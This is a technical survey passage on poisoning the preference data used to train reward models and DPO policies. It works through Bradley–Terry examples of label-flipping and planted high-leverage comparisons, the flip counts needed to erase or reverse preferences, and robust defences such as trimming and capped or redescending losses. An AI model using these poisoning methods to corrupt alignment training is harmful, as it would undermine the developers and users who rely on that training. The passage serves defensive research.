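Now suppose each comparison is corrupted independently with probability ε, and the adversary chooses only the values of the corrupted labels. It can change the observed probability on any comparison by at most ε. For p = 0.75 and small ε, the gap estimated by counting votes is off by at most about 4ε. With ε = 1%, the error is at least 0.22 if the adversary chooses which comparisons to corrupt and at most about 0.04 if it doesn't. With ε = 0.01%, these bounds become 0.022 and 0.0004.

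Chen and colleagues prove both limits for linear regression. For the larger one, they use a dataset in which the feature is 1 for a share ε of the records and 0 for the rest. Only the records with a 1 carry information about the coefficient, and an adversary who can choose which records to corrupt alters all of them. A coefficient of R then looks the same as −R, so the squared error is at least of order εR², and its square root is at least of order √ε. For corruption in random places, they set the feature to 1 everywhere, which turns regression into estimating the mean of contaminated numbers. The best possible error is then of order ε. Their algorithm nearly achieves this rate on arbitrary features, so the gap between √ε and ε is not due to a weak proof.

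They also show that random placement stops helping if the adversary can rewrite the features. For preference data, this would mean rewriting the responses in a randomly chosen comparison so that it tests the direction under attack.

The √ε limit is a worst case over datasets, reached only when some direction's share of the comparisons roughly matches the adversary's budget. In the dataset with 100 equal directions, a budget of 0.1% is too small to erase any preference. An adversary who concentrates it on one direction lowers the gap in that direction from 1.10 to 0.62, and for smaller budgets the damage shrinks roughly in proportion to ε.

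Assigning comparisons to annotators at random makes it harder for an attacker to concentrate false labels in one direction. If a tenth of annotators are dishonest and each direction has many comparisons, they will receive about a tenth of the comparisons in every direction, even the rare ones. To erase a preference with p = 0.75, an attacker would need to control a third of the annotators. Those annotators could answer honestly in the other 99 directions, so only 0.25% of the labels in the dataset would be false. The share of false labels that defeats every estimator can therefore be far smaller than the share of annotators an attacker must recruit.

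### What has been proved for preference labels

Many published lower bounds come from problems in which the learner observes numerical rewards. Zhou and colleagues argue that these bounds also apply to preferences, because a comparison reveals less than a reward does. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how the limits depend on coverage and the size of the reward gaps.

Coverage, written ξ, is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ, where x is the feature difference. It equals 1/100 in the dataset with 100 equal directions, and can't exceed 1/d when feature differences have length at most 1. When rewards are observed, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves a lower bound of order ζ/(nC) on the learned policy's loss, where ζ is the total size of the corruptions, n is the number of records, and C is a coverage constant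 analogous to ξ.

For preferences, Zhou and colleagues' best upper bound under this kind of coverage is of order ε/(γξ). They show that it matches the dε limit of Zhang and colleagues when ξ = 1/d, apart from the factor 1/γ, and conjecture that the dependence on 1/ξ is optimal in general. A direct calculation supports this conjecture, at least for errors in θ. If a share ξ of the comparisons test some direction, and the honest gap in that direction is close to B, an attacker can place all the false labels, a share ε of the total, on those comparisons. This changes the preference probability there by ε/ξ and the gap by about ε/(γξ), as long as the change is small. A slightly smaller honest gap could have produced the same labels, so no estimator can avoid an error of this order.

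Without a coverage assumption, the paper's upper bound on the data-weighted error is of order √ε/γ. According to the paper, the known lower bound, which concerns the trained policy, is only of order ε. For the reward estimate itself, the concentration argument shows that an adaptive adversary can force an error of order √ε. This argument doesn't settle whether the policy must lose that much.

The answer is clearer for Huber contamination of labels, where each comparison has the same probability ε of corruption. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, let the distribution of corrupted labels differ between comparisons. The adversary can therefore push each corrupted label in the most harmful direction, but it can't concentrate the corruption on particular comparisons. They proved a guarantee of order √ε for the trained policy, which Weng and colleagues improved to ε by analysing the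 same algorithm more carefully.

Weng and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can improve on ε. If every comparison has the same single feature difference, x = 1, fitting the labels by least squares amounts to estimating their mean, and no algorithm can do that with error below order ε + 1/√n. For the policy, they rely on a similar lower bound for choosing among a few actions with observed rewards. Their upper bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards and depends on how well the data cover the policy, but the lower bounds don't show that this factor is necessary.

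Less is known about Huber contamination of whole records, where the bad distribution also generates the responses. For linear regression with Gaussian features of equal variance, the best achievable error is of order ε regardless of the number of features. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) conjectures that similar dimension-independent rates are possible for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, but reports no known lower bounds for the family as a whole. Such rates wouldn't contradict the limit of order dε, because with Gaussian features almost every comparison gives information about every direction, so an adversary has no small, isolated group of comparisons to take over.

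## How much corruption does the standard Bradley–Terry fit withstand?

How much corruption the standard fit withstands depends on what the attacker can change. Croux and colleagues prove that an attacker who can add comparisons with feature differences of any size needs only a fixed number of them to ruin an ordinary logistic fit, however large the honest dataset is. The tolerated fraction therefore shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Zhou and colleagues consider an attacker who can only change labels, on comparisons whose feature differences have length at most 1. They prove that the error of the same fit is then at most proportional to the corrupted fraction, provided the comparisons cover every feature direction.

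### One bad comparison against a thousand

In the earlier example, response A cites one more source than response B in each of 1,000 comparisons. If annotators instead preferred A in 750 of them, the fitted θ would be log 3, or about 1.10. An attacker who flips 100 of A's wins changes the count to 650 to 350 and lowers θ to 0.62. Flipping 250 wins lowers θ to zero.

Suppose the attacker instead adds a single comparison in which one response cites 100 more sources than the other and loses. At θ = 1.10 the reward model gives this response a win probability of almost 1, so the record contributes almost −100 to the gradient. The new fit is again 0.62. A single record with a difference of 500 sources brings θ to zero. Larger differences make θ slightly negative, but never below about −0.001, so one record can erase the preference but can't create a strong opposite one.

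A comparison's leverage is the pull it gets from a large or unusual feature difference. Leverage does harm only when the label disagrees with the fit. If the response with 100 extra sources had won, the model would already have predicted that result, so the record would have contributed almost nothing and θ would have stayed at 1.10. Croux and colleagues call such records good leverage points, and call high-leverage records with the wrong label bad leverage points.

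They demonstrate both on a classic medical dataset of 39 observations with two explanatory variables, whose fitted slopes are 5.2 and 4.6. They add one observation and move it along a line. Moving it far out on the side where its label is correct leaves the slopes unchanged, but moving it far out on the other side drives them towards zero, and the share of observations the model classifies correctly drops close to 50%.

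*A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) describes the same asymmetry through the influence function, which measures how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of contamination at a given point. In the maximum-likelihood fit, a misclassified point's influence grows large as its features become extreme, while a correctly classified point's influence approaches zero. Changing only the label has bounded influence because the label can only be 0 or 1.

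### Why added records never make the fit explode

Croux and colleagues' first theorem is that if the fit to the honest records is finite, no finite number of added records can push it to infinity. Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll had claimed the opposite in 1989. The proof compares the total negative log-likelihood at a θ of large norm with the total at θ = 0. At θ = 0, each record contributes log 2, or about 0.69, whatever its features, so n honest records and m added ones give a total of about 0.69(n + m).

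If the fit to the honest labels is finite, no θ predicts all of them correctly. In every direction, θ gets at least one honest label wrong, and the loss on that label grows in proportion to the length of θ. Once θ is long enough, the loss on this label alone exceeds the loss on the whole dataset at θ = 0, so θ can't be the maximum-likelihood fit. The added records can't prevent this, because they can't reduce the loss on an honest record.

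In the example, 250 honest labels favour B, and each adds more than θ to the loss when θ is positive. If an attacker adds 100 records, 250θ must be less than 0.69 × 1,100, the total loss at θ = 0, so θ stays below 3.05. This bound is loose. Adding 100 ordinary wins for A raises θ only from 1.10 to 1.22.

### Why a few added records can make it implode

The second theorem covers the opposite failure, in which the weights go to zero. Two added records per feature are always enough to cause this. Croux and colleagues write the total as 2(p − 1), where p counts all the coefficients, including an intercept. For each feature, the attacker adds two comparisons with the same enormous difference A in that feature, no difference in any other, and opposite labels. Whatever the sign of the feature's weight, one of the two labels conflicts with it and adds a loss of at least A times the size of the weight.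 Unless the weight is tiny, this exceeds the loss of the whole dataset at θ = 0. The attacker can therefore make every weight arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough A.

The proof for ordinary logistic regression has an extra step because the model includes an intercept, which could offset the planted records. Such a fit would put all the honest records on one side of its decision boundary and assign high probability to the wrong label for some of them. Bradley–Terry fits normally have no intercept, since swapping the order of two responses should only swap the label.

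The theorem gives a number of malicious records that is sufficient but doesn't show that this many are necessary, and in the example one was enough. With 4,096 features, the construction needs 8,192 records to erase every weight, which is 0.8% of a dataset with a million honest comparisons. It needs only two to erase the weight of a single feature.

The number of planted records doesn't grow with the dataset, but their size has to. To push θ below 0.1 in the example, a contradictory pair needs a difference of about 225 sources. With 2,000 honest comparisons it would need about 450. If something limits the size of a feature difference, the attacker needs more records, and their number then grows in proportion to the dataset. At θ = 0, each planted loss cancels half its own length in the gradient, so erasing a lead of 250 takes a total length of 500:

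| Largest feature difference allowed | Planted losses needed to erase the preference | Share of the resulting dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 33% |
| 5 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.1% |

With a limit of 10, the share is 4.8% regardless of dataset size. The breakdown point is zero only because the limit goes to infinity.

Moderate outliers also do a lot of damage. Croux and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 100 observations of two features whose true weights were both 0.1414. They then added 11 observations whose features had about three times the usual spread, and reversed the labels that the model had generated for them.

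| | Honest data | With 11 bad leverage points |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the first weight | 0.003 | −0.119 |
| Average error of the second weight | 0.007 | −0.116 |
| Honest observations classified correctly | 63.8% | 59.4% |

The average weights fell by more than 80%, to about 0.02. Accuracy fell much less, probably because small weights with the right signs still put most cases in the right order. A weighted fit that ignores observations with outlying features stayed nearly unbiased.

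Implosion is also harder to notice than explosion. When a logistic fit explodes, its standard errors also explode, so an analyst can see that something is wrong. An imploded fit lacks this warning sign and looks like a fit to ordinary data in which the features don't matter.

### What a label flip does to the gradient

An attacker who can't write responses is limited to the feature differences x already in the dataset. The gradient formula shows that flipping a label changes the gradient by exactly +x or −x, whatever θ is.

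Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, base their analysis of label flipping on this property. They prove it for DPO with log-linear policies, where the shift is β times the feature difference, and for reward models with linear rewards. If training also adjusts the features, the shift becomes the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the parameters, which generally changes as training proceeds.

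Because the shift is constant, an attacker who wants to make some target θ the new fit must flip comparisons whose feature differences (winner minus loser) add up to the honest gradient at that target. In the example, the honest gradient is 750 − 1,000σ(θ), which is 100 at θ = 0.62 and 250 at θ = 0, matching the numbers of flips found above. With many features, the attacker needs at least as many flips as the length of the honest gradient at the target divided by the length of the longest feature difference.

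Deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard in general, but this offers little protection in practice. Yang and colleagues took 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit votes, and chose a target that seven particular flips would reach. Both of their search algorithms found all seven flips, and one algorithm took only about a seventh of a millisecond. Real attackers would face larger datasets and might not be able to reach their targets exactly.

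### How far a given number of flips can move the fit

How far a shift in the gradient moves θ depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as θ moves. If we divide the loss by n to make it an average, and every feature difference has length at most 1, then flipping a fraction ε of the labels shifts the average gradient by at most ε.

In any direction u of length 1, the curvature is the average of σ(θ·x)(1 − σ(θ·x))(x·u)². If reward gaps stay between −B and B, the first two factors multiply to at least γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)). The average of (x·u)² is at least ξ, the coverage of the worst-covered direction. The gradient therefore changes by at least γξ for each unit that θ moves, and θ needs to move no further than

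ε/(γξ)

to cancel the shift. The labels don't appear in the curvature, so an attacker can't flatten the loss at a given θ by flipping them.

In the example, ξ = 1 and γ is 0.1875 at a gap of 1.10. For 100 flips, the bound is 0.1/0.1875, or 0.53, and θ actually moves by 0.48, from 1.10 to 0.62. If the attacker instead flips 100 of B's wins, θ rises by 0.63 to 1.73, which exceeds the bound because the loss is flatter at larger gaps. The bound therefore has to use γ at the largest gap the fit can reach. At 1.73, γ is 0.1275 and the bound is 0.78.

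Zhou and colleagues prove the statistical version, which compares the corrupted fit with the true θ instead of the honest fit. Against an adaptive attacker who can change any fraction ε of the labels, the error is with high probability at most of order

(ε + 1/√n)/(γξ).

Their algorithm can handle labels with noise added for privacy. Without that noise, it is ordinary maximum likelihood with θ restricted to a bounded set. They note that an earlier analysis of a trimmed likelihood, which is harder to compute, gave a slightly worse rate of ε log(1/ε). No estimator can avoid an error of order ε/(γξ) in the worst case, so a better loss function can improve only the constant in that error.

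Correcting for privacy noise makes the fit more sensitive to malicious labels if the attacker changes them after the noise is added. When the noise flips labels at random at a known rate q, the correction multiplies every label by 1/(1 − 2q), including the malicious ones. This factor is 1.25 for a flip rate of 10% and about 2.2 for 27%. An attacker who changes labels before the noise is added gains nothing from the correction.

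With many features, the guarantee can be very weak even though it is proportional to ε. For 4,096 equally covered directions and B = 2, the factor 1/(γξ) is about 39,000. Any two vectors in the bounded set are at most 4 apart, so the bound is informative only when fewer than about 0.01% of the labels are false. The theorem also requires enough comparisons to cover every direction, at least 370,000 in this case for 95% confidence.

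These figures assume that all the flipped feature differences point the same way. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel. The sum of K feature differences has length at most √(Knλ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ, the counterpart of ξ for the best-covered direction. With 4,096 equal directions and 1% of the labels flipped, this limits the shift in the average gradient to about 0.0016, roughly a sixth of the simple bound of 0.01. Yang and colleagues use the same idea to certify that a target is out of reach. If no K flips can produce a shift as long as the honest gradient at the target, no attack with K flips can succeed. A target that fails this test isn't necessarily reachable.

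### What penalties and norm limits change

A common safeguard is to add a penalty (λ/2)|θ|² to the average loss, where λ now denotes the strength of the penalty. This raises the curvature from γξ to γξ + λ, so the same flips move the fit less. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that, for DPO, the penalty also pulls θ away from the unpenalised fit to honest labels. This adds up to λR to the gradient error, where R is the furthest training can move θ from the penalty's centre.

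In the example with 1,000 comparisons, a penalty with λ = 0.1 has these effects:

| Labels flipped | θ without penalty | θ with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| 100 of A's wins | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 250 of A's wins | 0 | 0 |
| 100 of B's wins | 1.73 | 1.06 |
| 250 of B's wins | ∞ | 1.63 |

The penalty works well against an attacker who exaggerates a preference, but it does not raise the number of flips needed to erase one, because its gradient is zero at θ = 0. For the same reason, a single planted loss with a difference of 500 sources still brings the penalised fit to zero. Before the fit reaches zero, the penalty increases the error relative to the honest value of 1.10, because it and the attack both pull the estimate toward zero.

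The conflict is worse with many features. Suppose each of 4,096 equally covered directions has an honest weight of 1.10. A penalty with λ = 0.001 raises the worst-case curvature about fortyfold, but it shrinks each honest weight to about 0.06.

Chi and Scott (2018), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, show how high-leverage outliers affect a different penalty, the lasso, which sets weak weights to exactly zero. They fitted a model with one relevant feature and 999 irrelevant ones, then added five and ten outliers. The relevant feature's weight shrank until it could not be told apart from the irrelevant ones, so the lasso could discard the only relevant feature.

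Restricting the length of θ rules out explosion and keeps γ from falling to zero, which is why Zhou and colleagues need it. With a limit of 2, flipping all 250 of B's wins would give θ = 2 instead of infinity. The restriction leaves implosion and reversal as easy as before.

A limit on the feature differences is more useful against planted records. Many language models rescale their last-layer activations to a nearly fixed length, which caps x automatically. How much this cap helps depends on the size of x in ordinary comparisons. If two responses to the same prompt typically differ by a tenth of the maximum, an attacker who writes its own responses has ten times the leverage per record, and 4.8% planted records would erase a 75–25 preference.

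When the features can predict every honest label, the unrestricted fit is infinite, so θ must be limited in some way. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, find that a few false labels can improve the estimate in this situation, because they contradict the perfect fit and so keep θ finite. The benefit lasts only while the number of false labels is at most on the order of the square root of the sample size. A developer can get the same stability without false labels by adding a penalty on the size of θ.

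### Where the ordinary fit is fragile

A tiny change to the data can reverse close rankings in the fit, even when no vote has unusual features. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. The site ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit that gives each one a single score. Every vote's feature difference has the same length, so no vote can have extreme features.

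Huang and colleagues approximated how much each vote moved the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Dropping 0.003% of the votes, equivalent to one or two in a dataset of 50,000, was enough to change which model ranked first. The scores hardly moved, but the top models were close enough for this to change their order. Flipping those votes would have had a larger effect than removing them. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were notably more robust.

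For a linear reward model, the ordinary fit is a reasonable choice when attackers can only change labels, feature differences are of similar length, and the comparisons cover every direction that matters. It then tolerates false labels about as well as any estimator can, and still recovers a clear preference when a substantial share of labels are false. It is a poor choice when outsiders can submit their own responses, because a few comparisons with extreme features can outweigh thousands of honest ones. Near-ties and rarely tested preferences are fragile in both cases and need more honest comparisons.

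The guarantees are less certain for reward models that adjust their features during training. The effect of a flipped label then changes as training proceeds, the loss can have several minima, and no fixed γξ limits how far training can drift. The gradient calculation still gives the immediate effect of a flipped label, but it doesn't bound the final error.

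## Which changes to the loss or the sample raise the tolerance?

Some of the ordinary fit's weaknesses have no remedy. If all 1,000 comparisons have the same feature difference, an attacker's 650–350 split is indistinguishable from an honest one under any loss. A different loss can help only when the feature differences vary, because the rest of the data can then provide a reason to doubt a false label or an unusual pair of responses.

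Most losses for preference data are functions f(g) of the reward gap g in favour of the response labelled the winner. The ordinary loss is −log σ(g). When θ = 0, every g is zero, so each comparison pulls θ towards its winner with the same strength per unit of feature difference. These pulls cancel if the feature differences, winner minus loser, add up to zero. A convex loss has no false minima, so θ = 0 is then a best fit, whatever the form of f. An attacker therefore needs just as many flips or planted records to make the fit implode to θ = 0 under any convex loss of this kind as under the ordinary one. To do better, a method has to give some comparisons less weight because of their features, discard some labels, or use a loss that isn't convex.

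### Discounting comparisons with extreme features

Croux and colleagues drop every record whose features lie far from the bulk of the data, then fit the rest by ordinary maximum likelihood. They identify the bulk with the Minimum Covariance Determinant, which searches for the three quarters of the records that form the most compact cloud. They then use the cloud's mean and covariance to compute each record's distance from its center, and drop records whose squared distance exceeds the 97.5th percentile expected for normally distributed data.

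With one feature, the cutoff is 2.24 standard deviations. If this kind of rule limited planted differences to 2.24 times the ordinary one, erasing a 750–250 preference would take about 223 planted losses, or 18% of the resulting dataset. Without the rule, a single loss with a difference of 500 sources was enough. When Croux and colleagues moved one outlier through their medical dataset, it affected the weighted fit only when it was close to the real observations.

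The rule is much weaker with many features. For 4,096 independent features, the typical distance is 64 and the cutoff is about 65. An attacker can put nearly all of that distance into one feature, so a planted comparison can be about 65 standard deviations out in the direction under attack and still pass. Catching it requires checking each direction separately, as spectral filters do. The rule also doesn't catch false labels on ordinary comparisons, because it doesn't use the labels.

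Croux and colleagues don't prove a breakdown point for the weighted fit. They say that calculating one is much harder than for maximum likelihood and depends heavily on the sample.

Yang and colleagues propose a similar rule for DPO, where flipping a label shifts that comparison's gradient by β times the feature difference. Trim-K ranks the comparisons by the size of this shift and removes the top K before training. Soft-Trim-K instead keeps the top K and gives the comparison ranked r a weight of e^(−(K+1−r)/τ), where τ controls how gradual the reduction is. In their main experiment, K is 48,000 and τ is 20,000, so the top-ranked comparison keeps 9% of its weight and the top K together keep about 38%. An attacker who can only flip labels can't influence the ranking, because flipping a label doesn't change the size of its possible shift.

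Their theorem compares the gradient on the trimmed, attacked data with the gradient on the full honest data. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the possible shifts in order of size, and N the number of comparisons. For any K flips, the two gradients differ by at most

(s₁ + … + s_K + K·s_(K+1))/N + K·s_(K+1)/(N − K).

The part divided by N accounts for the honest information that trimming loses, and the part divided by N − K accounts for flips among the comparisons that remain. Without trimming, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, which is always smaller than the bound with trimming. If every possible shift is 1 and K is 30% of the data, the bound is 1.03 with trimming and 0.30 without it.

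So the theorem doesn't show that trimming helps, and Yang and colleagues say that their guarantees don't rank the methods. Trimming can still help in practice. If the removed comparisons would have pulled θ in about the same direction as the rest, removing them changes the estimate little. In that case, the benefit is large if a few comparisons could shift θ much more than the others.

Yang and colleagues tested both rules on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the damage with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained policy matches the one that ordinary DPO learns from clean data.

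| Attack | Without trimming | Soft-Trim-K | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the comparisons with the largest possible shifts | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Flips chosen to reach a target policy (all methods with the same quadratic penalty) | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

The attack in the top row is ideal for trimming because it flips the comparisons that Trim-K removes. Trim-K reduced the divergence by only 9% under the targeted attack, which is more realistic. An attacker who knows the rule can flip comparisons that it keeps. In further tests on three datasets, the penalised versions of both rules beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. With fewer flips, losing information sometimes did more harm than the flipped labels would have done.

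### Discarding the labels that fit worst

Rules based only on features can't react to a false label on an ordinary comparison. A trimmed likelihood can, because it searches for the weights θ and the set S of (1 − ε)n comparisons that together give the highest likelihood:

maximise Σ log σ(g) over θ and S, where the sum runs over the comparisons in S.

The comparisons outside S are the ones whose labels contradict the fit most strongly.

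Suppose honest annotators split 750–250 in favor of A and an attacker flips 100 of A's wins, leaving 650–350. With ε = 0.1, the trimmed fit discards 100 of B's wins, so θ is log(650/250), or 0.96. This is closer to the honest value of 1.10 than the ordinary fit's 0.62. But trimming can't distinguish false labels from honest disagreement. If the attacker instead flips 100 of B's wins, trimming discards 100 of the 150 that remain and θ rises to 2.83, compared with 1.73 for the ordinary fit. The attacker still needs 250 flips to produce a tie. At 500–500, discarding 100 of A's wins fits the data as well as discarding 100 of B's, and the two fits give θ opposite signs.

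Finding the best set S is hard in general, so Mandal and colleagues alternate between two easier steps. Starting from θ = 0, they select the (1 − ε)n comparisons with the highest likelihood under the current θ, then refit θ to that selection. They repeat this until the log-likelihood improves by less than ε². Neither step can lower the likelihood, so the procedure always stops. They cite a 2022 result by Awasthi and colleagues that, for logistic regression and related models, such methods converge to a stationary point under certain assumptions. At a stationary point, small changes in θ bring little further improvement.

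The trimming procedure can stop at a stationary point that is the wrong answer. If 50 planted losses, each with a difference of ten sources, are added to the 750–250 dataset, the best trimmed fit discards all 50 and recovers θ = 1.10. But if the procedure starts at θ = 0, every record has the same likelihood, so the first selection is arbitrary. If it discards 50 of A's wins, the refitted θ is about −0.02. A's wins then fit worst, so the procedure discards 50 of them again and stops at that estimate.

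Mandal and colleagues note that the alternating method on its own works only when the attacker corrupts labels but not responses. They therefore estimate the covariance of the feature differences robustly, rescale the features, and filter out extreme ones before trimming. Their guarantee then covers an adaptive attacker who can change both labels and responses. The error in θ is of order

(ε/ξ) · e^√(log(1/ε)),

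times a factor that grows exponentially with the largest feature length. The e^√(log(1/ε)) factor makes the rate slightly worse than proportional. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% lowers the error about sixfold instead of tenfold.

The guarantee holds only if the learner knows ε and has at least on the order of d/ε² comparisons, and if ξ ≥ 5ε. In the dataset with 100 equally covered directions, ξ is 1/100, so ε can be at most 0.2%. This is just under the 0.25% that would let an attacker erase one preference held by 75% of annotators. With 4,096 equally covered directions, the limit falls to about 49 false records per million.

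### Capping the pull of each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but add an adjustable shift δ to its reward gap. The probability of the recorded label becomes σ(g + δ), and a penalty λ|δ| discourages the fit from using shifts where it doesn't need them. Their method, R³M, minimises

Σ [ −log σ(g + δ) + λ|δ| ].

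The effect of the shifts is easy to work out. Increasing δ slightly reduces the first term at the rate 1 − σ(g + δ) and raises the penalty at the rate λ. If 1 − σ(g) is at most λ, a shift isn't worth its cost and δ stays at zero. Otherwise, δ grows until 1 − σ(g + δ) equals λ. But 1 − σ(g + δ) is also how hard the comparison pulls on θ, per unit of feature difference. R³M is therefore equivalent to the ordinary fit with every pull capped:

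pull = min(1 − σ(g), λ).

Setting λ = 0.5 reduces the pull of a label that contradicts a gap of 2 from 0.88 to 0.5. After 100 flips of A's wins, θ is 1.00, close to the honest 1.10. After 100 flips of B's wins, it is 2.34, because the cap also weakens the honest labels for B that hold θ down. The capped loss is convex, so the attacker still needs 250 flips for a tie. A single planted comparison in which the response with 500 more sources loses still brings θ to zero, because the cap limits the pull per unit of feature difference but not the difference itself.

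Bukharin and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps is of order √ε + √(d/n), where d is the number of combinations of prompt and response. The theorem assumes that each corruption shifts the log-odds of a label by at most a constant C, and its bound grows exponentially with C. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an attacker who sets labels outright, because that would require an infinite shift.

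The theorem also doesn't show any benefit from R³M's shifts. It sets λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the log-likelihood over n comparisons, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the sum above. A pull can never exceed 1, so the cap never applies and every shift is zero. The theorem is therefore a bound for the ordinary fit with bounded rewards.

The best evidence for the cap comes from experiments on simulated robots. In the test that most resembled an attack, Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest true reward differences, then trained policies on the resulting reward models. The table gives each policy's return as a share of the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

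| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah: ordinary / R³M | Ant: ordinary / R³M | Hopper: ordinary / R³M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R³M did better in eight of the nine cases, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. At 25%, both methods had lost most of their performance.

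### Correcting for a known flip rate

If every label flips at random with a known probability q, a learner can correct for it exactly. The rDPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues does this by subtracting some of the loss that the opposite label would have had:

[ (1 − q)(−log σ(g)) − q(−log σ(−g)) ] / (1 − 2q).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the honest labels. In the gradient, it replaces the label values 1 and 0 with (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) and −q/(1 − 2q), where q is the flip rate. These are 1.125 and −0.125 when q = 0.1. Random flips at that rate turn a 750–250 split into 700–300 on average, and the corrected fit recovers the reward gap of 1.10 that the honest labels would give.

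An adversary chooses which labels to flip. If it flips 100 of A's wins, the corrected fit gives θ = 0.79, which is still better than the ordinary fit's 0.62 because the correction undoes part of the damage. But if it flips 100 of B's wins, the corrected fit gives 2.71, compared with 1.73 for the ordinary fit. The corrected θ becomes infinite after 150 such flips, when the split reaches 900–100, while the ordinary θ stays finite until all 250 of B's wins are flipped.

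Like the correction for privacy noise, rDPO magnifies malicious flips made on top of real random noise, by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q). Its loss has no lower limit either. When a label agrees with the fit, widening the gap always reduces the loss, so the coefficients grow without bound if the features can fit every label.

A learner can use the same flip rate more safely by building it into the model's predictions:

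−log [ q + (1 − 2q)σ(g) ].

This version gives every label a probability of at least q, so a label that contradicts the model adds at most log(1/q) to the loss, or 2.3 when q = 0.1. The label's influence on the fit falls to zero as the contradiction becomes more extreme. Weng and colleagues prove that, when labels are flipped at random, this version's error in predicted probabilities is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2q), up to logarithmic factors. They also show that no method can improve on this dependence on q, so the altered rDPO loss isn't necessary for a good rate.

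*Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (Hung, Jou and Huang, 2016) traces this approach to a 1988 paper by Copas. In the 2016 simulations, the approach classified most accurately when few labels were wrong. As mislabelling became more common and depended on the features in complicated ways, a method that makes no assumption about the flip rate became more accurate.

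### Losses that ignore extreme contradictions

The method that overtook it was their own γ-logistic regression, which has a redescending loss. This means that the pull of a contradicting label eventually falls back towards zero as the gap grows. The fit maximises

Σ σ((1 + κ)g)^(κ/(1 + κ)),

where κ > 0 controls how strongly it discounts contradictions. (The method's name comes from the usual symbol for κ, but γ already stands for curvature here.) Each comparison's weight in the gradient equals its term in this sum. With κ = 1, a label that contradicts a gap of 2 has a weight of 0.13 and one that agrees has a weight of 0.99. At a gap of 5, the contradicting label's weight is below 0.01.

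A loss that estimates reward gaps correctly can't favour the majority, even if it is redescending. If the honest gap is z, the better response wins e^z times as often as the worse one, so the pulls of honest labels cancel only if each of the rarer votes pulls e^z times as hard. The loss can, however, give less influence to comparisons with large gaps. In the ordinary fit, a label that contradicts a gap of 5 pulls 1.4 times as hard as one that contradicts a gap of 1. In γ-logistic regression with κ = 1, it pulls about 1/45 as hard.

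This helps when an attacker flips easy comparisons and honest comparisons with smaller gaps test the same features, but not when the attacker flips near-ties. On 1,000 identical comparisons, γ-logistic regression returns the log-odds of the recorded labels for every κ, so a 650–350 split still gives an estimate of 0.62.

The same calculation contradicts Hung and colleagues' claim that a large κ gives a consistent estimate at any flip rate if labels flip equally often in both directions. With 10% random flips, a 750–250 preference gives θ = 0.85 for every κ, not 1.10. But in their simulations with eight features and flip rates of 5–10%, the method's average estimates of the nonzero weights were within 2% of the true values.

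Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, bring the idea to DPO. Their method, Hölder-DPO, minimises the average of

−(1 + κ)σ(g)^κ + κσ(g)^(1 + κ).

The pull of each comparison is proportional to σ(g)^κ (1 − σ(g))², which goes to zero as contradictions become extreme. There is a proof that the influence of a flipped label vanishes in this limit, and that ordinary DPO, rDPO and three other variants lack this property. Influence measures only the effect of tiny amounts of contamination, so the result doesn't establish what fraction of false labels the method tolerates.

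At the default setting, κ = 2, the pull is proportional to σ(g)²(1 − σ(g))², which is the same for g and −g, so agreeing and contradicting labels pull equally hard. On identical comparisons, any majority, even 501–499, therefore drives θ to infinity. Training can still identify which response annotators prefer, but not by how much, because the size of the reward gap depends on when training stops or on a penalty.

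Fujisawa and colleagues also assume that flipped labels would have almost no probability under the true preferences. This is reasonable for a false label on an easy comparison, but an attacker can choose near-ties, where either label is plausible. Their experiments used only random flips. With 40% of the labels flipped in a multilingual dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's responses to the reference responses 63.1% of the time after training with Hölder-DPO, 58.0% with ordinary DPO, and 57.4% with rDPO, which is designed for random flips.

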